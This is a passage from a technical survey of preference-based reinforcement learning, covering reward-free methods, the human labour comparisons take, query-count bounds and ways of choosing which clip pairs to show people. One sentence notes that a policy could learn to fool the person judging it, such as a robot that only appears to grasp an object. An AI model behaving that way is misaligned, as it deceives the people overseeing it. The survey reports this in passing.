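Suppose two clips have two steps each, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1. If the policy would choose the recorded actions of clip 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2. If the probabilities for clip 2 are 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.05. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is then $0.2/(0.2+0.05)$, or 80%. If the person does prefer clip 1, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in clip 2. The unknown constant also disappears, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together.

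Hejna and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy if people follow the regret model and give unlimited answers. With limited answers, many policies fit equally well, and some favour actions that appear in no clip. To discourage this, the program gives the losing clip slightly less weight. The loss then falls when the policy makes the recorded actions in both clips more likely, which keeps the policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

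The main tests of Contrastive Preference Learning used six simulated tasks for a robot arm, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. When given direct measurements of positions, it beat a method with a reward model in five of the six tasks. When given camera images and one comparison for every two clips, it did about as well as that method on most tasks. It also trained 1.6 times as fast and needed less than a quarter as many parameters. But a program generated the answers from the regret of each clip, so the answers fit the regret model by construction.

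Hejna and colleagues also used real people's answers about two simulated walking robots, with 100 or 500 answers per dataset. The table compares their method with two that fit a reward model. One of these, Preference Transformer, uses a network that can take a clip's earlier steps into account.

| Robot and recordings | Simple reward model | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
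|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed with expert behaviour | 100 | 110 | 109 |
| Walker, from a policy still learning | 72 | 77 | 48 |
| Hopper, mixed with expert behaviour | 89 | 87 | 109 |
| Hopper, from a policy still learning | 60 | 79 | 72 |

The result depends on the dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker score was poor because a single person gave the answers by following rules planned in advance, which may not match regret. If so, the method, like the 2017 one, works well only when people judge in the way it assumes. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) nevertheless builds on the method, citing doubts about summed reward and the computational difficulty of reinforcement learning.

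Hejna and colleagues show that Direct Preference Optimization, a method for training language models on people's comparisons, is a special case of their formula in which each clip is one step long and both clips start in the same state.

### DPPO and SP3O

Contrastive Preference Learning replaces one assumption about how people choose with another. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) try to avoid such assumptions in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, since a person may pay attention to only part of a clip. For each clip, their method, DPPO, measures the average distance per step between the recorded actions and those the policy would take. It then trains the policy to make this distance smaller for the preferred clip than for the other one.

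DPPO still fits a model to the answers, but that model predicts which of two whole clips a person would prefer instead of assigning rewards to steps. DPPO uses this model to label many more pairs of recorded clips. At first the model's predictions could differ sharply between two almost identical clips, so An and colleagues trained it to treat heavily overlapping clips as nearly equal. With 100 to 500 human answers per task, DPPO matched or beat methods with a reward model on every task tested. On some complex tasks, it also beat methods that learned from the true reward.

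Both methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, so people never see what the new policy does. SP3O, the 2026 method of Assmus and colleagues, collects new comparisons throughout training. It asks a simulated person to compare each pair of clips 50 times and uses the share of answers favouring each clip to estimate how much better one is. If 40 of the 50 answers favour clip 1, the estimated difference is $\ln(40/10)$, or about 1.4. SP3O then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, in proportion to this estimate.

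Assmus and colleagues proved a result about the relation between clips and whole trajectories. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average over a whole run. Let $J_{\text{clip}}(\pi)$ be the average score of a clip of $L$ steps, counting both the reward in the clip and the reward expected after it. Then

$$\nabla J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla J_{\text{clip}}(\pi),$$

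where $\nabla$ stands for the direction in which to change the policy's parameters for the fastest improvement. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20-step clips, the factor is about 5.5. It affects only the size of the change, so comparing clips improves the policy in the same direction as comparing whole runs.

The proof requires clips from the current policy, drawn in the right proportions from early and late parts of its runs. It also requires people to forecast correctly what reward the policy will receive after the clip ends, to account for the part of the run they don't see. The result therefore doesn't apply when people judge only what happens in the clip, as the contractors in 2017 had to.

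In the longest simulated runs of the Ant, the Half-Cheetah and the Swimmer, SP3O with at least one of the clip lengths tested beat three other methods that do not use a reward model. Assmus and colleagues did not compare SP3O with a method that uses one.

### What leaving out the reward model saves

Without a reward model, the policy can't exploit predicted rewards that are too high, as policies did with the frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues. But it can still learn to fool the person making the comparisons. A robot that only appears to grasp an object would win comparisons under any of these methods, and the policy would learn this behavior directly from the person's answers.

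Contrastive Preference Learning reduces computation, but not the number of labels needed. The smaller datasets in its main tests had about 10,000 comparisons each, and the denser ones compared every possible pair of 2,500 clips, or about three million pairs. To learn from only 100 or 500 human answers, Hejna and colleagues had to fit a model that predicts the answers, as DPPO does, and use it to label further pairs. Errors in that model can still make the policy worse, although the policy can't exploit them by trying new actions, because the model labels only recorded clips.

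SP3O needs far more answers. Its main experiment used ten runs of 1,000 steps per update and 20-step clips, which gave 2,250 pairs per update. With 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, the total was more than 11 million simulated answers. Because SP3O has no reward model, it can't evaluate new behaviour without new answers, so it needs them throughout training. Assmus and colleagues suggest fitting a model that predicts the person's answers, but they acknowledge that this could bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

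## How much human work the comparisons take

The main SP3O experiment of Assmus and colleagues used more than 11 million simulated answers. At four seconds each, a person would need about 12,500 hours to give them, or roughly six years of full-time work. Whether anyone can use a method with real people depends on this labour, which has several parts:

$$\text{human time} = \text{set-up} + (\text{queries} \times \text{time per query}) + \text{waiting}.$$

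Researchers mostly report the number of queries, which says little about the total unless the other terms are small.

### Answering time in 2017

The contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average query.

| Task | Queries | At 3 seconds each | At 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | 700 | 35 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Backflip | 900 | 45 minutes | 75 minutes |
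| Atari game | 5,500 | 4.6 hours | 7.6 hours |

Christiano and colleagues report between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. The Atari contractors must therefore have averaged about 3.3 seconds per answer, near the fast end of the range of response times. The comparisons for the backflip took less than an hour, or under four seconds each.

People saw very little of what the agent did. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run's 50 million. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes, or about 1% of the 70 hours of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1% in the conference version of their abstract and at less than 1% in another version. The second figure fits the Atari runs much better.

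### Set-up and waiting

Set-up took the contractors only a few minutes, even with the practice games for Atari. Waiting is a bigger problem, because an Atari run took about a day and queries arrived throughout. The contractors answered 500 before training and the other 5,000 at a falling rate. If the run advances at a steady pace, about 1,450 queries come due in the first tenth of the day and about 1,260 in the whole second half. At four seconds per answer, that is 40 minutes of work per hour at the start and 7 minutes per hour in the second half. One person would have to be available for 24 hours to do about six hours of work.

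Contractors signed up for slots in a shared spreadsheet. Sometimes the server ran out of clips, and they had to wait a minute and reload the page. Christiano and colleagues suspect that human labels did slightly worse than scripted ones partly because different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and partly because they worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

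Waiting can take up most of a session even when there are few queries, as it did for the students who taught the Hopper a backflip with RIME.

*FARPLS* (2024) presents a system for comparing videos of robots. Sessions in its user study lasted 90 to 120 minutes, including instructions, loading times and a closing survey. The researchers subtracted loading time from their measure of labelling time, which makes sense for comparing two interfaces but understates how much time participants spent. They also asked participants how mentally challenging and how boring the work was, which the time per answer doesn't measure.

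### Long trajectories or short clips

Longer trajectories require fewer comparisons, but each comparison takes longer. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, which used whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time. At four seconds per clip comparison, these figures imply that each comparison of whole trajectories took more than 40 seconds.

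This is a rough estimate across very different experiments. Scripts gave some of the 2014 answers, so those took no human time. The hundredfold increase in comparisons isn't due to clips alone, since learning an Atari game from its screen is much harder than learning which of 25 cells a person likes.

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) adds that longer trajectories may take more mental effort to compare, as well as more time. A person comparing two long runs has to remember what happened in each and weigh a good start against a bad finish. The survey suggests letting people adjust the length during training, or letting the agent choose it based on how detailed an answer it needs.

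Clip length involves a similar trade-off for the algorithm. Knox and colleagues expect longer clips to make credit assignment harder but to show more varied combinations of events. The error bound of Assmus and colleagues implies that when people compare single steps, the shortest clips, some error remains no matter how many answers they give.

### How many answers a ranking takes

Suppose an agent has produced 100 trajectories. There are $100 \times 99/2 = 4{,}950$ pairs, so comparing every pair at four seconds each would take five and a half hours, and much longer if the trajectories are long. Some early methods required a person to compare every pair. Wirth and colleagues object that this ignores the difference in effort between getting a person's answer and running the agent again, which is usually much easier.

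People don't need to compare every pair, because if A beats B and B beats C, A can be ranked above C without asking. A program can insert each new trajectory into a ranked list by asking a person to compare it with the middle one, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 573 comparisons for 100 trajectories.

No method can do much better. There are $100!$ possible rankings, and a yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of those that remain. It carries at most one bit of information, so a full ranking needs at least

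$$\log_2(100!) \approx 525$$

answers. Random pairs are far less efficient. To settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, the person has to compare those two directly, and only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbours. If the program draws pairs at random and may repeat them, it needs about 25,600 draws on average to hit all 99.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that ranking $K$ options takes on the order of $K^2 \log K$ comparisons with random pairs, but only $K \log K$ with sorting. Sorting adds waiting, however, because each question depends on earlier answers. It also relies on those answers being correct and consistent, and no ranking can fit the answers of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

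Mistakes also reduce the information in each answer. If 5% of answers are wrong, as the 2017 method assumes, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits, and the minimum number of answers for a full ranking rises from 525 to about 735. If 20% are wrong, each carries at most 0.28 bits. A person who answers in two seconds and is wrong 20% of the time therefore provides less information per minute than one who takes four seconds and is wrong 5% of the time. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls such noise the most substantial problem with human preferences.

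An agent needs to find good behaviour, so people don't have to rank the bad trajectories against each other. Finding the best of 100 trajectories takes only 99 comparisons if people compare each new trajectory with the best so far and make no errors.

Features can reduce the number much further, because an answer about two trajectories then also gives information about the others. Suppose the person's utility is a weighted sum of two known features. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the ranking, and each pair of trajectories divides the circle of possible directions into two halves, one for each answer. All 4,950 pairs together cut the circle into at most 9,900 pieces, and every direction within a piece gives the same ranking. Since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ is more than 9,900, 14 well-chosen answers are enough to find the right piece, and with it the ranking of all 100 trajectories.

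The drop from 525 answers to 14 depends on having the right two features. A neural network that starts from pixels has to learn from the answers both which features matter and how much.

### What theory says about the number of queries

Theorists have worked out how many answers are enough to guarantee a policy whose average total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Most of these results assume that people make mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features.

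Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of answers needs to grow no faster than

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \kappa = 2 + e^{R} + e^{-R},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible difference between the total rewards of two trajectories. The formula leaves out constants and factors such as the length of a run. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of answers, and so does doubling the number of features.

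The factor $\kappa$ reflects how little information an answer gives about the size of the difference when one trajectory is far better, because the person will almost certainly choose that one. $\kappa$ is about 10 when $R$ is 2, 150 when $R$ is 5, and 22,000 when $R$ is 10. If the agent can earn reward at every step, $R$ grows with the length of the trajectory, which is another reason to use short trajectories. Zhan and colleagues also analyse comparisons of two actions in the same state, where $R$ becomes the largest difference a single action can make. This $R$ is often much smaller, but the person has to judge the long-term consequences of each action.

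The number of states and actions does not appear in the formula, because the agent finishes exploring before it asks the person for any comparisons. While exploring, it learns how its environment works and collects trajectories that differ in as many features as possible. Earlier algorithms asked for comparisons throughout exploration, so their formulas also contained a term that grew with the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and $\kappa = 10$, that term is 10,000 times as large as the one for learning the reward. Exploring first also means that the person never has to wait for the agent. However, if nobody knows any useful features, each combination of state and action becomes a feature, and the number of comparisons then depends on the number of states and actions.

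Asking everything at once may seem to contradict the Pong experiment, in which early labels produced an agent that rallied endlessly. But those labels were about an untrained policy, whereas Zhan's algorithm deliberately seeks out varied behaviour. The search it uses to do so is computationally intractable, according to Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their own method needs only an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and they proved a bound of

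$$\frac{\kappa d^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is lower than the bound of Zhan and colleagues if $d$ is smaller than $\kappa$, and higher otherwise.

A second version of the method collects many trajectories, then asks about the most informative pairs in a batch. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of training rounds, and several people can answer a batch at the same time. On a cartpole task with a scripted teacher, this version needed far fewer queries than the first and reached the highest performance. Such savings are not guaranteed. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the number of answers must grow in proportion to the number of rounds for the agent to perform well while it learns.

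Work from 2026 relaxes some of the assumptions. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, replace the weighted sum of features with a much wider class of smooth functions. They proved that one answer per pair of runs is still enough for the policy to approach the best possible, even though the answer reveals neither the size of the difference nor the step that caused it. Over $K$ comparisons, the total reward lost by not yet knowing the best policy grows at most as

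$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}},$$

where $\beta$ is larger for smoother functions. With $\beta = 2$ the exponent is 11/12, so to halve the average loss per comparison, the guarantee requires 4,096 times as many answers. For extremely smooth functions, it requires about four times as many.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the theory to tasks with several aims and comparisons with four possible answers. Fitting a reward to these answers is harder because the procedure can get stuck at a local optimum. The paper suggests choosing the most informative pairs to keep the number of queries feasible for human experts.

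These formulas are more useful for showing what increases the number of answers a task needs than for predicting that number. A task needs more answers when it has many features, a strict standard, or trajectories that differ enormously in reward. With $d = 10$, $\kappa = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and all constants set to 1, the bounds of Zhan and Schlaginhaufen both come to a million answers, but in experiments on small tasks, a few dozen are often enough.

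### Is it still worth saving labels?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further was already yielding diminishing returns. They estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. On these figures, a tenfold cut in labels would reduce the total cost from $61 to about $29, but another tenfold cut would save only about $3 more.

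Akrour, by contrast, said in the 2024 talk that it is unrealistic to expect people to give the 500 or more answers that methods with neural networks need. Older methods needed far fewer. Wirth and colleagues found that 5 to 40 preferences were typically enough on standard small problems.

But those problems came with hand-made features, and scripts usually gave the answers. Having few features also doesn't guarantee that few answers will be enough. The best version of a chess program trained on preferences used only 15 features but needed 2.12 million preferences. They came from databases of annotated games, were noisy, and had not been chosen to be informative. Collecting that many on request, at four seconds each, would take more than 2,300 hours.

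Making 500 comparisons at 3 to 5 seconds each takes 25 to 42 minutes, so the number isn't unrealistic by itself. Akrour's objection is much stronger when a comparison takes longer or only one particular person can make it.

Akrour's own project concerns crop management, where a program decides when to plant and how much to water and fertilise. A farmer can't judge a growing season from a two-second clip. If comparing two seasons took one minute, 500 comparisons would take more than eight hours. Another farmer with different priorities would have to start again, and pooling their answers would produce a compromise that might suit neither. Akrour also objects to pooling in the 2017 experiments, where several people shared the labelling. It did little harm there because the contractors all followed the same instructions, but it would defeat the purpose of a personalised system.

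The costs also change when a task needs expert judgement. If a specialist earning $100 an hour gave 5,000 answers at 30 seconds each, the labour would cost about $4,200. If the computing still cost $25, halving the number of labels would cut the total cost almost in half.

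## Choosing which pairs to show

Active querying means choosing pairs of clips so that each answer improves the policy as much as possible. If the Hopper falls over in the same way in both clips, the answer carries no information. A question is also wasted if one clip shows a fall and the other a clean backflip, because the program could have predicted the answer.

Calculating that improvement directly takes too much computation. Akrour and colleagues used the expected utility of selection instead, but programs with neural networks need a rougher substitute. Most substitutes measure how much an answer would improve the estimate of the reward, but a better estimate doesn't always lead to a better policy.

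### Disagreement and information gain

The cheapest substitute is ensemble disagreement, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. The program fits $K$ reward models to the same labels, and model $i$ predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability $p_i$. The score of a pair is the variance of these predictions,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(p_i - \bar p)^2,$$

where $\bar p$ is their average, and the program shows the pairs with the highest scores. If models that fit the same labels predict different answers, the labels collected so far don't settle the matter, and a new one might.

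Expected information gain measures how much an answer would narrow down the reward function. The unit is the bit, and the measure of uncertainty is the entropy $H$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Let $w$ stand for the unknown weights of the reward function. The information that an answer gives about $w$ equals the information that $w$ would give about the answer, which is much easier to calculate. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, therefore score each pair by

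$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

$H(\text{answer})$ is the program's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term subtracted from it is the person's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would still be if the program knew exactly what the person wanted. A pair scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. The criterion therefore favours questions that are easy for the person, even without a separate term for ease.

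### When one pair is a coin toss

Suppose three reward models are equally credible, and the program can show the person one of two pairs of clips. The table lists each model's probability that the person will prefer clip 1, with the uncertainties and the information gain in bits.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
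| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.027 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

A program that chooses pairs by disagreement shows pair A, and one that chooses by information gain shows pair B. The answer to A is harder to predict, but mostly because the person can hardly tell the clips apart. If model 2 is right, they are equally likely to pick either clip, and if either of the other models is right, they still pick the worse clip 30% of the time. Neither answer raises any model's probability above 47%. With pair B, the person will probably pick clip 1, which changes the models' probabilities little. But if they pick clip 2, which has a chance of about 11%, the probability of model 3 rises from 33% to 94%.

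The two criteria are closely related. As long as the models' predictions don't differ too much,

$$I \approx 0.72 \times \frac{\text{variance}}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

The denominator is largest when $\bar p$ is one half, so a given amount of disagreement among the models yields the least information gain there. If all the models predicted exactly 0.5, the variance and the information gain would both be zero, and neither criterion would choose the pair.

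An older criterion, volume removal, lacks even this protection. It favours the pair whose answer should eliminate the most candidate reward functions. For two options, its score is $1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2$, which depends only on the average prediction $\bar p$, so pair A would score 0.50 and pair B 0.19. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice achieves the highest possible score. In their example, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second because the answer would cut the range in half, but nobody can tell those speeds apart. They argue that the method has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before it reaches a useless one.

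### Testing easy questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on 100 simulated users in each of four tasks. Information gain learned the users' weights faster in every task and led to fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions.

Fifteen people then took part in tests with a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 took part in tests with a Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the program had learned from those questions.

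This is good evidence against volume removal, but the participants saw no random pairs. In the simulations, random pairs led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain. The method also depends on an accurate model of when people make mistakes, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the model is wrong, the program may avoid questions that the person could have answered.

Since every question takes time, the program also needs a rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the information gain of each pair and stop when even the best pair has a negative result. They proved that this is the right time to stop. Information has diminishing returns, so no later question can be worth more on average than the best one available now. If the penalty is 0.1 bits, for instance, the program should ask about pair B but not pair A. Somebody still has to decide how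 many bits a minute of a person's time is worth, and in their simulations the researchers tuned the penalty on simulated users.

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the program picks one question at a time. It is guaranteed to gain at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence would if it can ask three times as many questions.

All of this assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) applies the same criterion to rewards that can be any smooth function of the features. Its example is a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A weighted sum would need several features, such as the distance to each target, but a smooth function needs only the speed and angle of the shot. The method still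 needs a short list of features, a requirement that neural networks were meant to remove.

### Comparing the best policies of two reward functions

A program can also bring the policy into the question directly. It draws two reward functions at random from the posterior distribution, finds the best policy for each, and shows one trajectory from each policy:

$$r_1, r_2 \sim P(r \mid \text{labels}), \qquad \pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi} J_{r_i}(\pi), \qquad \tau_i \sim \pi_i,$$

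where $J_{r}(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward function $r$. Each draw is a guess at what the person wants, and the person says which guess led to better behaviour. Both trajectories are the best available according to some reward function that fits the labels, so the program doesn't waste answers on behaviour that no plausible person would want. Novoseller and others published an algorithm of this kind in 2020 under the name dueling posterior sampling.

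One disadvantage is the computation, since the program must solve two reinforcement learning problems for each question. Another is that the program can draw the same reward function twice. If only two reward functions remain and they are equally likely, half of all questions will compare a policy with itself.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, avoid the first problem by choosing among ready-made candidates. They also need only one neural network. After training it, they examine how the loss changes as the parameters in the last layer move away from their trained values. If a parameter can change a lot without making the fit much worse, the labels have not determined its value, so the program treats it as uncertain.

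The program draws a set of parameters from this distribution and picks the candidate that scores highest under them. It then picks a second candidate to compare with it, balancing the strength of that candidate with how uncertain the outcome of the comparison is, where more of each is better.

No people took part in the tests. On a two-dimensional test function with a narrow curved valley, the method's final error was 44% lower than that of an older Bayesian method. In the other test, a small language model wrote pairs of replies and a separate model compared them. With 1,400 answers, the best version predicted 59.7% of new comparisons correctly, against 56.1% with random pairs. With 3,500 answers, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Some of this larger gap is probably chance, because it comes from a single run and random pairs did worse with more than twice as many answers. Cercola and colleagues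 did not test whether the predictions led to a better policy.

### Questions about behaviour the policy will never show

Choosing pairs by disagreement sometimes works no better than choosing them at random, or works worse. If the clips come from the agent's whole history, one possible reason is that the reward models disagree most about unfamiliar behaviour, which may be irrelevant to what the agent is currently learning. Suppose the Hopper can already jump and has to learn to rotate. The reward models may still disagree strongly about an odd way it lay on the ground once in the first few minutes. A human comparison involving that clip would improve the reward model overall, but it wouldn't change the policy because the Hopper no longer lies on the ground.

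Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this query-policy misalignment. They demonstrated it with PEBBLE, which takes its clips from the agent's stored past experience. The agent had to cross a 10-by-10 square to reach a goal. When the program chose clips at random or by disagreement, most came from parts of the square that the current policy no longer visited.

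The remedy is for the program to pick pairs at random from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. It needs only one reward model, because it no longer measures disagreement between models. It also takes half of the policy's training experience from those trajectories, so that the policy learns most where the reward model is most accurate.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks and three tasks for a robot arm. A script answered the questions. The method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with disagreement on all six movement tasks. Performance got worse when they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history instead. On some tasks, an agent trained with the method learned faster at first than one trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once the answers ended.

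The choice of questions doesn't explain all of this improvement. The method also cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. In experiments that added one change at a time, recent questions worked best when combined with the extra training on recent experience.

In the 2017 experiments, random pairs sometimes beat pairs chosen by disagreement. A likely reason is that three reward models give a poor estimate of uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues themselves called this estimate a crude approximation. Misalignment can't explain the result, because they took their clips from recent trajectories, and Hu and colleagues say that methods of this type don't have the problem. Wrong answers to hard questions can't explain it either, because the scripted teacher in these experiments never made mistakes.

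### Recent clips can look too much alike

Asking only about recent behaviour creates a different problem, because ten trajectories from almost the same policy are likely to look alike, and people struggle to rank similar clips. If the total rewards of two clips differ by 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, so the answer provides less than 0.002 bits of information about which clip is better.

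This difficulty never arose in Hu's experiments because a script always picked the clip with the higher total, however small the difference. The experiments therefore show that recent clips are relevant to the policy, but not that people can compare them. Choosing the recent pairs with the highest information gain could reduce the problem, since that criterion excludes near-ties.

It can also be worth asking about behaviour that the policy doesn't currently show. Hu and colleagues illustrate misalignment with a person who has to answer a question about not harming people when the robot can't yet grasp a block. The answer doesn't help the robot learn to grasp, but it could matter a great deal later. In a simulation, the program can wait until the policy does something harmful and then ask about it, but a real robot may have hurt someone by then.

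### Choosing by value instead of reward

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses misalignment when the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The agent never acts during training, so there is no recent behaviour to compare. The program instead chooses pairs with differences that could change which behaviour is best.

The program fits several reward models and trains a value function $V_i$ on each one. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can collect from a given point onwards, so it takes later consequences into account. For every pair of trajectories, the program then calculates

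$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_i(\tau_2)\big) - \big(V_j(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|$$

and shows the pair for which this is largest. The number is high if one value function rates $\tau_1$ far above $\tau_2$ and another rates it far below. Reward models can disagree about many details that make no difference to the best policy, and this criterion gives such details less weight.

The theoretical version of the algorithm resembles drawing two reward functions at random and comparing their best policies. It considers only policies that are best under some plausible reward function, but it looks for the two policies that the remaining reward functions disagree about most.

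Yang and colleagues allowed ten questions per task, each comparing two 50-step clips. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, OPRIDE reached an average score of 65.3. The next best method scored 57.0, and a method that chose pairs by disagreement scored 30.4. These methods also differed in other ways. A second experiment, on seven tasks, is more informative because it changed only how the program chose its questions.

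| Choice of the ten pairs | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 |
| Disagreement between reward models | 56.8 |
| Disagreement between value functions | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models did worse than choosing them at random on four of the seven tasks. Choosing them by disagreement between value functions did best on all seven. Its advantage was largest on a task in which the arm inserts a peg, where it led to a score of 79.0, compared with 13.8 for random pairs and 9.7 for disagreement between reward models.

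Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, which is too few to teach a robot arm to insert a peg, so most of what the agent learned must have come from the recordings. On some tasks, the recordings were almost enough on their own. An agent trained with a reward of zero for everything scored 57.5 at pushing an object, and OPRIDE scored 59.1. On a sweeping task, the scores were 29.0 and 78.5, so the answers mattered there. The main text of *OPRIDE* doesn't specify whether people or a script answered the questions, so the result is not evidence that ten answers from a real person would be enough.

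### Producing behaviour worth asking about

A program can only show clips the agent has already produced. If all of them are poor, even the best choice of pairs won't reveal much about good behaviour. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the agent seek out behaviour that is both promising and uncertain.

The agent learns a model of how its actions change the world and uses it to imagine what would happen over the next $H$ steps. It scores each imagined trajectory by

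$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r u^{r}_t + \lambda_d u^{d}_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q u^{q}_H\big),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat q_H$ the predicted reward after the imagined part ends. The terms $u^r$, $u^d$ and $u^q$ measure uncertainty about the reward, the effects of actions and the later reward, and each $\lambda$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. The agent takes the first action of the best trajectory and then plans again. When choosing questions, the program likewise prefers pairs with a high predicted reward and high uncertainty about it.

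On ten Meta-World tasks, with answers calculated from the true reward, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1% over the course of training, compared with 60.8% to 62.6% for the three comparison methods. With the same planning but without this rule for choosing questions, UBP2's rate was 69.3%, so the rule accounts for about half of the improvement over the best of the three.

UBP2 chooses pairs from the agent's whole history, which Hu and colleagues found to be wasteful. But they picked clips at random, so they found good behaviour only by luck. Nabail and colleagues search the history for clips with a high predicted reward, which show behaviour that the policy is likely to move towards. The two results are therefore compatible. Both methods select clips of behaviour that matters to the policy, and a clip's age is only a rough guide to whether its behaviour matters.

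### Constructing a pair from scratch

Scoring every possible pair is slow, and the best pair in a collection may not be very good. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) calculate the ideal pair directly. They represent each option as a point in space, described by a list of numbers, and assume that the person has an ideal point $w$ and prefers whichever option is closer to it.

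They also assume that people give unreliable answers if the options are nearly identical, or so different that there is little basis for comparing them. The best pair is then

$$p = \mu + r\,v, \qquad q = \mu - r\,v,$$

where $\mu$ is the current estimate of $w$, $v$ is the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain, and $r$ is a moderate distance. If the program is trying to find someone's favourite shade of blue and is mainly unsure how dark it should be, it shows one shade a little darker than its current estimate and one a little lighter.

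The method outperformed random selection of pairs with simulated users and in tuning the controller of a simulated robot. Nadagouda and colleagues also tested it on one person's stored judgements of text summaries. The program couldn't generate new summaries, so it looked for existing pairs close to the ideal one. The method predicted the person's preferences about as well as one that scored every available pair, and it chose pairs much faster.

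None of these tests trained a policy by reinforcement learning. Applying the method to clips would be harder, because a point in the space of clips may not correspond to anything the robot can do. Controller settings don't have this problem, since the program can try almost any combination of them.

### Targeted questions with explanations

A program may also have information about the person's wishes before its first question. Merker and colleagues consider a person who has demonstrated how a robot arm should carry a cup of coffee without paying much attention to how close the arm came to people. If the program treats every part of the demonstrations as intended, it starts with a wrong estimate of the distance the person wants and must use its first questions to correct it.

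Their program estimates which features the person neglected. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the other relevant features, discards what they seemed to show about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, have a weight near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain criterion favors pairs that differ in them. The program can also show the person which features remain uncertain and ask them to concentrate on those.

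With simulated answers, the targeted questions led to rewards 13.0% higher than questions chosen by ordinary information gain after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 versions of two tasks. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one version, where the simulated teacher had neglected both the robot's distance from a person and the direction it pointed a utensil.

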